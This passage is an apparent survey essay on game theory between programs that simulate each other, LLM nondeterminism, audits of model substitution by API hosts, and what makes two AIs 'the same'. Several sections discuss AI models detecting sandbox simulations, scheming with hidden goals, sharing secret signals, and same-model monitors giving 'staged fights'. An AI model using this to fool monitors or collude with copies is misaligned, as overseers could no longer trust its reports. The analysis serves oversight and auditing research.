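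Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The argument depends on what the programs do, not how they are written, so an extra space in the code does not prevent cooperation. FairBots in different programming languages cooperate, and so do many that use different proof systems. But the argument does not inherently favour cooperation. Oesterheld points out that the same reasoning leads to mutual defection if each program instead defects when it can prove that the other defects, and cooperates otherwise.

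A real program cannot search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of the theorem still holds for programs that check all proofs up to a sufficient length, even if the two programs use different limits. A greater practical difficulty is that the opponent may be a large neural network, and it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets a payoff of 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. For PrudentBot to cooperate with copies of itself, it has to look for the second proof in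 a slightly stronger proof system, which assumes that the system used for the first proof is consistent.

### Running the opponent

A neural network is easy to run even when nobody can prove anything about its behaviour, so the obvious program would run the opponent's program and copy its move. If both players hand in this program, neither copy ever finishes, because Alice's runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and so on.

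Oesterheld's 2019 program avoids this with a small change. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it passes its own code to the opponent's program as input, runs that program, and copies the resulting move.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and both players submit this program. Alice's program has a 5% chance of stopping at once. Otherwise it calls Bob's, which also has a 5% chance of stopping at once, and so on. The chance that the chain is still going after n calls is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 36% after 20 calls and 0.6% after 100. This chance shrinks towards zero, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is 1/0.05, or 20 calls, counting Alice's program as the first. The last call cooperates outright, the call before it copies that move, and the cooperation passes back up the chain to Alice's program. Bob's program goes through a similar chain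 with the same result, so both always cooperate and each player gets 3.

Now suppose Bob hands in a program that always defects. Alice's program cooperates outright 5% of the time. The other 95% of the time it runs Bob's program, finds that it defects, and defects too. Bob averages

0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15

instead of the 3 he would get with a cooperative program. Alice averages 0.95, which is only 0.05 less than she would have had by always defecting.

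Bob cannot gain by defecting only occasionally, either. With these payoffs, a player's defection adds 1 to his own total and takes 3 from the other's, whatever the other does. If Bob's program defects with probability q, Alice's program defects with probability 0.95q, so Bob averages

3 + q − 3 × 0.95q = 3 − 1.85q

and he loses by any amount of defection. By the same calculation, the program is in equilibrium with itself for any ε up to 2/3. A smaller ε punishes defection more reliably but makes the chain longer, with an average of 100 calls when ε is 0.01.

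Alice's simulation reproduces the agent and its situation exactly, except for the random draws, because it runs Bob's actual code on the input that the code receives in the real game. Bob therefore cannot write a program that cooperates in the simulation and defects in reality, since its input is the same in both. Alice's real move copies the simulated one, so Bob has an ordinary reason to submit a cooperative program. The simulated move may be much less useful as a forecast. If Bob's program defects half the time, a single run doesn't help Alice predict its move in the real game.

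Oesterheld's program cooperates with FairBot, but like FairBot it also cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. He is not sure that this is a fault, because the unconditional cooperator's owner may have chosen it at random from several programs, including one that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the unconditional cooperator. A program that exploits the unconditional cooperator would then lose the other program's cooperation. He thinks this possibility matters against an opponent who knows the theory, but much less in a tournament where many entrants have simply written bad programs.

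### Three players and shared draws

With three players, each program has two others to check. If each run starts both of the others with probability 0.95 (ε = 0.05), it leads to 1.9 further runs on average, so the number of runs tends to grow. Cooper and colleagues show that such a tree of simulations may never finish. Here the chance that it finishes is only about 5%.

Their solution makes all the simulations stop at the same point. It treats a program's randomness as part of its input, given as an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The program looks for the first number below ε. If that number is at the start of the list, the program acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it runs every player's program, including its own, on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. Each simulated program is then closer to that first number below ε than the program that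 called it, so the tree of simulations has a limited depth.

The programs act as if they were playing a repeated game whose earlier rounds are simulated. Each program responds to what every program did in those rounds, for instance by punishing whichever defected first. A simulated program has no information about how many rounds follow its own, so it cannot detect that it is in a simulation. Many of the runs are duplicates. For small ε, the average running time is infinite if the program repeats them all, but finite if it stores each result and reuses it.

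What such programs can sustain depends on whether they share their random numbers. If all players' programs use one common list, Cooper and colleagues prove a full folk theorem: the programs can sustain any reachable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold her to. They get this without comparing texts, and so without CliqueBot's fragility. (Roughly speaking, the programs do for themselves what a trusted third party does in the joint simulation of Kovarik and colleagues.)

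The theorem fails if each program has its own private list. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates have stolen 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14, leaving nothing for those who cooperated. At most two can do this, and the first pirate always has priority. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. Two lawyers enforce an even split of 9 each, whatever the third pirate does, but one lawyer cannot stop a thief. So the other two pirates must hire lawyers at the same time to keep the first from profiting by theft.

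Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4 and bases this choice on a number beyond the stopping number, so that within any one simulation she defects either in every round or in none. The other two programs each simulate her on their own private lists. Each catches her with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. She averages 10.75 gold pieces, more than the 10 she gets by cooperating, and she still averages more than 10 if the others respond to her thefts by stealing too. With a common list, both would have seen the same simulated theft and hired their lawyers together.

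Oesterheld says in the interview that in such a case, one program might punish the thief because it has simulated a world in which everyone punishes her, while another cooperates because it has simulated a world in which everyone cooperates. The real outcome then matches neither simulation.

A thief might try to get around a common list by also using private random numbers. In Cooper and colleagues' design, a simulated program that reads its private list outputs a special marker instead of a move, and the other programs can treat that marker as an offence. Oesterheld concedes that this may be too harsh, since a player can have innocent reasons for private randomness, such as choosing a password.

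Private lists are enough in some games, such as those where each player's move changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, regardless of what the others do. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 is one example. In these games, each punishment hurts the defector by the same amount whether or not anyone else joins in, so the punishers need not coordinate.

Running the opponent several times can also help. In one of the paper's games, the first player has $3, which she may keep or send to the second player. Money she sends doubles to $6, and the second player either keeps it all or returns $4. Suppose the first player's program runs the second player's program once and sends the money if that run returns $4. A program that keeps everything a quarter of the time passes this test 75% of the time and then collects $3 on average. It earns $2.25 overall, more than the $2 earned by a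 program that always returns $4. If the first player's program runs the second player's program twice, on independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return $4, the program that sometimes keeps everything passes just 56% of the time and earns $1.69. The second player then does best by always returning $4. In this equilibrium, the second player's program doesn't simulate any other program, so the repeated runs do not cause an endless tree of simulations.

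Cooper and colleagues prove that even repeated runs cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates if their programs work only by running one another and have no shared random numbers. The proof assumes that the programs do not punish others by refusing to finish. Exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain is still an open question.

### Paying to look

In the games above, every program could simulate the others at no cost. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other, and she has to pay to do it. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in an account that earns no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble each earn $25,000. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to steal, in which case Alice loses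 her $100,000 and Bobble ends up with $150,000. Alice expects theft and declines the offer, so neither earns anything.

Bobble then shares enough of the code for Alice to hire a programmer, who charges $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and report what it will do. If Alice always paid the programmer, Bobble would always instruct the AI to cooperate. But then Alice could save the fee and trust the AI without checking, and Bobble would be tempted to steal again. In the useful equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random, with odds that neither can gain by changing.

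Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever the AI would have stolen, so it is worth exactly its price when the AI steals 7% of the time. Bobble earns $25,000 for certain from an honest AI, and $150,000 from a thieving one if Alice trusts it without simulating. Honest and thieving AIs earn Bobble the same on average when Alice trusts without simulating one time in six. In equilibrium, Alice therefore simulates five times out of six, and the AI steals 7% of the time. Alice averages $16,250 and Bobble averages $25,000.

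If the fee falls to $1,000, Alice still simulates five times out of six, because that rate depends only on Bobble's payoffs. But Bobble's rate of theft falls to 1%, and Alice's average payoff rises to $23,750. At fees above $20,000, the arrangement no longer pays her.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that, as in this example, cheap enough simulation creates a new equilibrium that is better for both players whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated (leaving aside some cases with ties). In these games, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if that player could credibly commit to a move in advance. The players may still not reach the new equilibrium. Alice and Bobble's old one also survives, because if Bobble nearly always steals, Alice does best to walk away without paying for a simulation.

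In other games, simulation can harm one or both players. When one player's gain is the other's loss, it can help the simulator only at the other's expense. Other games show how it can hurt both. In one example, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. The second person then protects the money with a four-letter password. If the first person guesses it, she steals the money and gets 200, while the second ends up with −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to prison, which costs her 999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation she doesn't guess, and they start the business. If she can cheaply simulate her partner choosing the password, she will steal the money. Her partner expects this and refuses to start the business.

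Kovařík and colleagues assume a perfect simulation but discuss what could go wrong in practice. Bobble might give Alice fake code, or change the code after she has tested it. The AI might also be able to tell the sandbox from the real account, and they expect this to become harder to prevent as AI systems become more capable.

### When simulation reveals only the odds

The programmer in Alice's case learns what the AI will do, including how its random choices will come out. But an AI may have a source of randomness that nobody else can predict, so Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, study simulation that reveals how likely an agent is to make each choice, but not which one it will make. In rock-paper-scissors, this kind of simulation doesn't help a player against a robot that picks each move at random a third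 of the time. If the simulation also predicted the robot's choice, the player could win every round.

In one version of the trust game, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each earn $20,000. If it defects, Bob takes her $100,000. Before deciding, Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot and learn how likely it is to cooperate. Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still lend after seeing the odds. He can keep lowering the rate until it is just above 83.3% (100/120), the point below which Alice loses money on average by lending. The $2,000 doesn't affect her decision to lend, because she has already spent it. But at that rate she earns almost nothing by lending and can't recover the fee, so she has no reason to simulate. Without simulation, the only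 equilibrium is for her not to lend.

Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can trust the robot partially. Suppose she can place the money where it is harder to steal, so that she and Bob each earn $10,000 if the robot cooperates and she loses only $25,000 if it defects. The robot cannot tell which kind of trust she has chosen. Full trust is now better for Alice than partial trust only if the robot cooperates more than 88.2% (75/85) of the time. Bob wants full trust, which is worth far more to him, so he chooses a robot that cooperates at that rate and no more often. Alice then expects to earn about $5,900 from full trust, which more than covers the fee. Both make a profit in the resulting equilibrium, where Bob mostly hands in this robot and occasionally one that always defects, while Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes gives partial trust without simulating.

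The robot cannot see how far Alice trusts it, and this matters because Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the odds alone never helps in a game where the robot observes her choice before it acts. But unpredictable draws can make simulation safer for someone with a secret. A partner who picks a password uniformly at random loses nothing if the other partner learns only that every password is equally likely.

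### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Simulating another player can also harm the person who does it, even when it is free and optional. The 2023 paper gives an example in which Ann chooses up or down and Ben chooses left or right. Left is better for Ben whatever Ann does. Ann's best reply to left is down, which gives her 2 and Ben 1. But if Ben expects Ann to simulate him, he can choose right, knowing that she will foresee it and play her best reply, up, which gives her 1 and Ben 2. Ben gains because her simulation lets him commit to a move first, and she then has to adapt to it.

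Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has a similar disadvantage. Its usual name is *agent simulates predictor*, and the forum post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* introduces it as a problem where more computing power seems to hurt. The agent is powerful enough to simulate the predictor in full. The predictor cannot run the agent, but it understands the agent's decision rule and knows how much the agent can compute. (Anyone who tries to forecast an AI more capable than herself is in the predictor's position.)

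Suppose the agent's rule is to calculate everything it can and then take whatever pays most given the results. The agent runs the predictor and learns the forecast. It then treats the content of the opaque box as fixed, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor can deduce this without running the agent, because the agent will take both boxes whatever its simulation shows, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent collects $1,000.

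A weaker agent that follows functional decision theory cannot calculate the forecast, so it takes one box, as it would in the ordinary problem. The predictor understands that rule too, so the agent gets $1,000,000.

Slepnev made the problem precise by letting both sides search for proofs. The agent can search through much longer proofs than the predictor can, but the predictor may assume that the agent's proof system is consistent. This lets the predictor rule out that the agent will prove something false about its own payoffs and act on it.

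Computing power alone does not cause the loss, because an equally powerful agent that took one box whatever its simulation showed would get the million. The predictor could foresee that choice just as easily. It is hard to find a general decision rule that leads an agent to take one box in this way. In the similar version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent choose in advance how to respond to each thing she might see. But the powerful agent derives the forecast by reasoning instead of seeing it, and it is unclear which results of its own reasoning an agent should treat as observations and which as fixed facts on which to base its choice.

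*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* by Abram Demski, a post listed in LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor*, proposes one solution, which is to treat the later results of the agent's reasoning as if they were observations. After only a little thought, the agent chooses a policy for responding to whatever it may work out later, and then keeps to it. Because the agent does not yet know the forecast when it chooses, it can see that a policy of taking one box goes with a full box. The timing is difficult, because an agent that chooses too early may know too little about the world to choose well, while one that waits too long may already have worked out the forecast.

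Another reply is that the problem is not new. If the agent's rule already determines what it will do after the simulation, the choice that matters is the earlier choice of rule, which is an ordinary Newcomb problem. This is a good answer for a designer deciding what kind of agent to build, but it is less help to an agent that has already run the simulation and found the box empty.

In an interview on AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy says that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves" Newcomb's problem and related paradoxes. Infra-Bayesianism, which she helped to develop, is a theory of learning for agents too small to contain an exact model of their world. But in the usual form of Newcomb's problem, the agent cannot calculate the predictor's forecast before choosing, so a solution does not automatically extend to an agent that can.

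## One language model run twice

When Alice's program runs Bob's code on the input and random numbers that Bob's program will get in the real game, the result is the move Bob's program will make. A second run of a large language model is less dependable, because two runs can differ even with the same model, question and settings. In a workplace, they rarely share all three. It is therefore not obvious when two runs are runs of the same AI, or what they must have in common for someone to predict one from the other.

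### Why the same question gets different answers

A commercial language model service can give two different answers to the same question, even at a *temperature* of zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each *token* (a word or piece of a word). At zero, the model always takes the most likely token. The random draws then drop out of the formula a = F(θ, x, r), so the program, weights and context should completely determine the answer.

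Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes differences between runs to the way computers add. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250, and the remaining 3.4 is lost. This makes the order of addition matter. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up a huge number of products for each token, so a different order gives slightly different probabilities. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards then follows from a different context.

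A language model can give different answers to the same input because a server handles requests from many users together in a *batch*. The software divides up its sums differently for large and small batches, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the service is. A user's answer can therefore change because of other users' requests, which are not in her context and which she cannot see. Another common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics processor may finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order. According to Thinking Machines, however, a language model in use typically contains no operation for which this matters, and a server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice produces exactly the same results.

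The company gave Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence for its explanation. The new routines are slower, and in a separate trial with a smaller model, a server took 42 seconds to do work that took 26 seconds with the usual ones. The new routines also guarantee repeatable results only on the same hardware and software, because a different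 type of processor or software version may do the arithmetic differently.

Strictly speaking, the runs that differed did not share the same F, because the order of addition is part of the program and it varied with the load on the server.

This variation may not affect a decision. The first split in the Feynman answers didn't change the facts, because Queens is in New York City. Similarly, a model that strongly favours refusing to delete some records will refuse at any batch size. But if "I can't" and "Certainly" are almost equally likely as its opening words, the model may refuse an instruction when the server is quiet and follow the same instruction when it is busy. Testers who run such a model once at temperature zero see one of its possible decisions and may mistake it for the only one.

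Small numerical differences can also build up during training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers, and its weights are adjusted according to the scores those answers receive. The software that generates the answers and the software that adjusts the weights are supposed to use the same model, but they usually compute slightly different probabilities. In one of Thinking Machines' training runs, which didn't correct for this difference, the scores collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the company either corrected for the difference or made the two sets of calculations match to the last bit.

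### Testing whether two services run the same model

Many companies host the same downloadable models. A customer who tests a model through one host and uses it through another assumes that both run the same model, but a host can save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper one. A model's answers vary from run to run even without a substitution, so an auditor can't detect one by comparing two texts and needs a statistical test.

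An auditor first has to decide what counts as the same. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service with a reference copy of the model at the same sampling settings. It counts any observable deviation as a difference, whether the host has replaced the model, trained it further, stored its weights less precisely or inserted extra instructions. The auditor's prompts must look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest host that recognised them could send them to the genuine model, and the auditor would then be testing an agent that ordinary customers don't get.

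*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses a looser standard. Honest hosts choose their own temperature, exclude unlikely tokens, penalise repetition and add default instructions, usually without documenting these choices. The test therefore allows for a range of them and flags individual answers that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write.

The auditor runs the advertised model on her own machine and measures how surprising it finds each token of an answer. The surprise is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, so an unlikely token has a high surprise. The score for a whole answer is

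z = (total surprise − expected total surprise) / standard deviation

Suppose that at each of 30 steps the model has only two candidate tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. An honest answer contains three of the unlikely tokens on average. An answer with seven of them scores about 2.4, and one with eight scores just over 3.

A higher temperature makes all of a host's answers more surprising, so the auditor first finds the single temperature at which the scores for the whole set of answers balance around zero. She then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, she generates honest answers herself under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations. She chooses the threshold so that honest answers from any of these configurations exceed it at most 5% of the time.

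TokenRhythm tried the test on 26 apparently honest services that offered one of two models. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every service. TokenRhythm also simulated dishonest services by mixing real answers from substitute models with answers generated from the advertised one. When a substitute gave one answer in ten, the test used 200 requests and detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit of this size cost less than $0.16 in fees. Two older methods, including the rank-based test, detected nothing when a substitute gave one answer in ten and they had to tolerate the same range of honest configurations. However, TokenRhythm ran this comparison itself and had adapted both methods.

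The test did worst when the substitute was a close relative of the advertised model. In one set of trials, the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, replaced Qwen3.8-27B under the hosts' default settings. The test detected the substitution 69% of the time when the old model's answers came from an independent host, but never when they came from the developer's own platform. Even when a quarter of the answers were substituted from that platform, the test detected it only 7% of the time. Both hosts offered the same old model, so the difference presumably came from how they served it. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a service has not substituted the previous version.

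Customers may also want to know whether one service has changed over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a question of whether the weights are the same at two dates, though its list of possible changes also includes new system prompts (the standing instructions at the start of a context), which don't change the weights. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly request a single token and compare the average logarithms of the probabilities that the service reports. They use averages because these figures, too, usually vary from run to run. Their test can detect a single step of further training and costs a thousandth as much as earlier methods, but it works only if the service discloses its probabilities. API-TAIL needs only text from the service, but it also requires the advertised model's weights,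 so outsiders can't use it if the developer keeps those weights secret.

None of these tests directly shows whether a decision carries over. One step of training will rarely turn a refusal into compliance, so Chauvin and colleagues' test may flag a change that doesn't matter to a particular user. API-TAIL's audit prompts are ordinary conversations, programming tasks and mathematics, so a service could pass and still respond differently when a manager orders it to delete records. Detecting that difference requires testing the service with such orders.

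### Seven senses of "the same AI"

People also call two AIs the same for reasons other than shared weights. The forum post *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes seven senses: the two may share pretraining (the first and broadest stage of training), exact weights, context, internal activations, memory, reward or role in training. The post applies these distinctions to the question of whether two individual actions come from the same AI.

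Suppose a company trains several AI agents on practice cases and then puts them to work in its records office. One agent, the clerk, receives an order to delete the audited records and writes a script to do it.

A reviewer then looks for faults in the script. It has the clerk's weights, and the company adds the request for a review to the end of the clerk's transcript. In the evening, a night clerk with the same weights takes over writing scripts. It starts a fresh conversation, but both clerks can read and add to the office's file of notes, which no one else can do. A monitor reads the clerk's transcript for signs of misconduct. The company made the monitor by training the clerk's original pretrained model further for this purpose. A partner from another developer writes parts of the script, taking turns with the clerk in the same transcript. In training, the company gave the clerk and partner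 one joint score for whether their script worked, and it scored reviews separately, by human ratings.

| Shared with the clerk | Reviewer | Night clerk | Monitor | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Weights | yes | yes | no | no |
| Context | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Activations | yes | no | no | no |
| Memory | no | yes | no | no |
| Reward | no | no | no | yes |
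| Role in training | no | yes | no | yes |

No two rows are alike, and no other agent is the same as the clerk in every sense. Which row matters depends on what one wants to predict.

Shared pretraining helps to predict general tendencies. For example, two models with a common training history are more likely to both scheme, meaning that they pursue hidden goals while appearing obedient. Such models may also have similar goals and internal concepts, which would make it easier for them to settle on secret signals. So if the company discovers that the clerk schemes, it should trust the monitor less. But if the clerk refuses one order, the company cannot infer whether the monitor would have refused it.

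One run of a language model can be used to predict another if the weights, context and settings are the same. Suppose a model working as a clerk refuses to delete records after learning of an audit. With the same settings and the clerk's transcript, a night clerk running on the same model would refuse as often as the clerk does. In its own conversation, the night clerk may never learn of the audit, and may then delete the records.

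Shared context indicates what two agents know. The partner has read about the audit, so it cannot be acting in ignorance of it. But another developer's model may respond to the same facts quite differently.

*Activations* are the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads and writes. In a standard language model, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. The reviewer reads the clerk's transcript from the beginning with the same weights, so it works from the same activations. If the activations at the manager's message contained a signal to misbehave, that signal would be available both when the model wrote the script and when it reviewed it. If the model then reported nothing wrong, its report would be poor evidence that the script was safe. If the company put the review instructions at the start of the transcript instead, all the later activations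 would change, although nearly all the text would be the same. Activations can also change slightly if the software recomputes them instead of reusing stored ones, for the numerical reasons above.

Two agents that share memory can carry out one plan. Once the weights stop changing after training, the notes may be the only place where an agent's knowledge and aims can develop from one day to the next. To predict what the night clerk will do, reading the notes may help more than testing the weights again.

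Training pushes agents to help each other when they share a reward. The clerk and its partner were scored together, so training encouraged any joint strategy that raised their score, even though their models come from different developers. Conversely, a single model can play three opponents in a game and receive a separate reward for each. Training then encourages each player to pursue its own reward, but because the players share activations, training can also shape most of the model's internal processing to help all three.

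A shared role in training helps to predict how the model behaves across different conversations. The clerk and the night clerk should have similar habits because training rewarded both for scripts that work, whereas it pushed the reviewer towards what human raters liked. The model can have different habits in different roles only if it can tell the roles apart from the context, because the same weights produce its behaviour in all of them.

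A comment on the post adds *revealed identity*, which depends on whether an AI treats another as itself and cooperates with it accordingly. Unlike the seven senses, which describe how two agents came about and what they have in common, revealed identity describes how they behave, so researchers have to observe it. It is the most relevant to whether a copy's decision gives the real agent a reason to do the same, since an agent may have exactly the same weights as the copy and still be indifferent to what the copy decided.

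A duplicate of the notes file is usually good enough for a simulation. If a sandbox gives the duplicate to a copy of the clerk, the copy's next decision will be as informative as if it had read the original. But notes the real night clerk adds later will not reach the sandbox, so the copy becomes a worse guide the longer the real office runs.

### Kulveit's grove

Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, argues that people are wrong to expect an AI to have one self, as a human does. A person's body, mind and motives nearly always go together, so we don't need to specify which of them we mean when we say that someone climbed Everest. He finds plants a more helpful comparison. Pando is a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens that grow from one root system. Each trunk is in one sense an individual, since it can be cut down while the others stay standing, but in another sense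 the whole grove is a single organism.

For an AI, the individual could similarly be one conversation, all conversations with one set of weights, a family of models that keeps its name and manner through many updates, or all similarly trained models together. It could also be a *character*, such as the polite assistant called Claude. The same weights could support a sneaky character too, which Kulveit calls Fraud. He also thinks that, with enough data, developers could train a different model to take on Claude's character fairly well. If he is right, a different model with the right character may predict some of an agent's decisions better than a copy of the agent's weights with the wrong instructions. He offers no measurements of how well this would work.

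According to Kulveit, people who picture an AI as a human may think it more consistent than it is and read too much into how it resolves one artificial dilemma. They may also overlook that similar AIs could coordinate without communicating. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard because the same brain controls both hands and knows what each is about to do, but a staged fight is easy. A developer who uses one copy of a model to catch another's mistakes might likewise get a staged fight rather than a real one.

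One of Kulveit's arguments for such coordination concerns prediction. Suppose system A expects system B, which has a similar design and training, to act in a certain way. On evidential decision theory, he writes, A should treat this as evidence that it will do the same, and so "The prediction itself becomes a reason for action." Similar systems do provide evidence about each other. But evidential theorists choose the act that would be the best news, and the news that one will probably defect does not make defecting any better. Kulveit's alternative argument does not require the prediction to be a reason. If A works by making its own predictions come true, predicting that systems like it will defect will lead it to defect. He does not establish that language models work this way.

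His practical advice doesn't depend on either argument. He recommends that researchers check whether a safety conclusion still holds if the individual is taken to be the conversation, the weights or the character. The sabotage test at UK AISI, for instance, examined particular sets of weights with particular instructions, so its result may not hold for the next model with the same name.

### Identity by function

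Philosophers have long doubted that manufactured objects have clear conditions of identity at all. If the owners of the ship of Theseus replace its planks one by one, it is hard to say at what point, if any, they have a different ship. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes that for AI systems the parts need not matter. Two systems are the same at a given time if they meet three conditions:

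- They have the same technical function, such as predicting credit risk from financial records.
- They have the same *trustworthiness profile*, the list of commitments that each must keep, for example about accuracy, fairness and reliability.
- They have the same *trustworthiness level*, a number that sums up how well each is keeping its commitments.

A system counts as the same at two times if it meets the same conditions at both. In a simple example, accuracy is the only commitment. The level is 1 when accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 when it is between 70% and 90%, and 0 when it is below 70%.

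Two parcel-sorting machines with completely different models inside can therefore be the same system. On the simple scale, this would hold even if one sorted 99% of parcels correctly and the other 91%, though the second would make nine times as many errors. Conversely, a system whose accuracy drops from 92% to 85% because the world has changed is no longer the same system, even if its weights haven't changed. Two hospitals might also buy copies of the same tool for finding bone fractures in X-rays, then retrain them, one carefully and the other carelessly. Once the carelessly retrained copy performs worse, the two copies are different systems.

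Ferrario's treatment of repairs is less clear. In his example, a bug reduces a fitness app's performance, and engineers restore it to the original level with a new model and the same commitments. Ferrario concludes that the old app did not persist. But his formula compares only two moments, and the function, profile and level are the same before the bug and after the repair. His conclusion requires the additional condition that the system worked properly the whole time between those moments.

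This kind of identity is of little use for predicting a decision. We can call two systems the same only after measuring how well both behave, so calling them the same gives no further evidence that they behave alike. Two systems with equal scores may also fail on different cases. For example, one might refuse to delete records but approve fraudulent invoices, while the other does the reverse.

A related question is whether a copy inherits the trust people have in the original. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, use "copy" broadly, for a system built with the same learning method on different data or with a different method on the same data. In their example, a bank has a credit-scoring model that performs well but discriminates against some groups. The bank trains a second model on the same records with different settings,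 and retrains the first on a local branch's records. They define four grades of trustworthy copy (justifiably, equally, weakly and almost trustworthy), based on how many of the original's outputs a copy preserves and how close its outputs are to the original's. They also study copies of copies.

Ceragioli and Primiero cite earlier work on ordinary programs, which found that an inexact copy inherits its original's violations of safety rules but not necessarily its compliance. So if the copy is safe, the original is too, which would be useful to anyone who tests a copy to learn about the real agent. But the result does not transfer directly to machine-learning systems, whose outputs are probabilistic. A sandboxed language model is also not automatically a copy of the required kind, since the real agent may meet situations that the copy never did.

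Regulators have to decide such questions even without a theory. Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one for border control, must show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it. The law treats the system as a new one, which needs a new assessment, after a "substantial modification". This is a later change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Act therefore addresses whether a system remains the same over time, but Ferrario (2026) points out in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that it has no rule for when two systems on the market at the same time are the same, at least for high-risk systems that are not part of an already regulated product.

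This matters when an authority finds a fault in one system and must decide whether the seller also has to fix a version sold under another name. The authority may also have to decide whether tests of one version count for the other. European law on medical devices already lets a manufacturer use clinical data from one device for another if the manufacturer shows that the two are technically, biologically and clinically similar.

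For AI, Ferrario suggests that an auditor check, in order, whether two systems have the same intended purpose, the same commitments and the same current level of performance. If any check fails, the evidence for one system does not apply to the other. In his main example, a vendor offers airports two face-recognition systems with equal accuracy but charges much more for the faster one. The authorities regard the two as the same because passengers have to queue anyway, while the vendor regards them as different because it counts speed as part of proper performance. The outcome depends on whether speed is among the commitments and how much weight it has in the overall score. Ferrario acknowledges that there is no universal formula for this score and wants providers to declare and justify theirs. He presents his procedure as a way to make such disputes open to inspection, and nobody has yet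 validated it as a compliance test.

### What to keep of a retired model

An investigator may want to know why a model acted as it did a year ago, after its developer has withdrawn it. If the developer has deleted the weights, only a related model can stand in. If it has kept them, she still has just one of the things that determined the action. She also needs:

- the instructions, including any that the host inserted without telling the user
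- the rest of the context, including the conversation and any notes the agent could read
- the tools and the replies they gave, since a search of today's file server will return today's files
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, the cut-off for unlikely tokens and any penalties for repetition
- the surrounding software that assembled the context, called the tools and divided work among agents
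- the numerical software, the precision of the weights and the type of processor.

How much of this she needs depends on her question. To estimate how often the old model would have obeyed a certain order, she can run it many times, and small differences in arithmetic will probably matter little unless the choice was nearly a tie. To reproduce one answer word for word, she would also need the original random draws. Unless the server was already using the fixed-order routines, she would also need the sizes of the batches in which it processed the request, which hardly anyone who uses a commercial service could supply.

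If a developer promised to keep only the weights, people would therefore have to guess at much of the agent. Hosts often don't document their sampling settings, and even the original developer's service may not run the plain model. TokenRhythm's researchers found in earlier work that a model developer's own service applied a penalty of about 1.5 to tokens that had already appeared. That service passed the audit in *API-TAIL* only because the researchers had included such penalties among the configurations they counted as honest. An archivist who restored the weights without the penalty could get a model that writes noticeably differently from the one people used.

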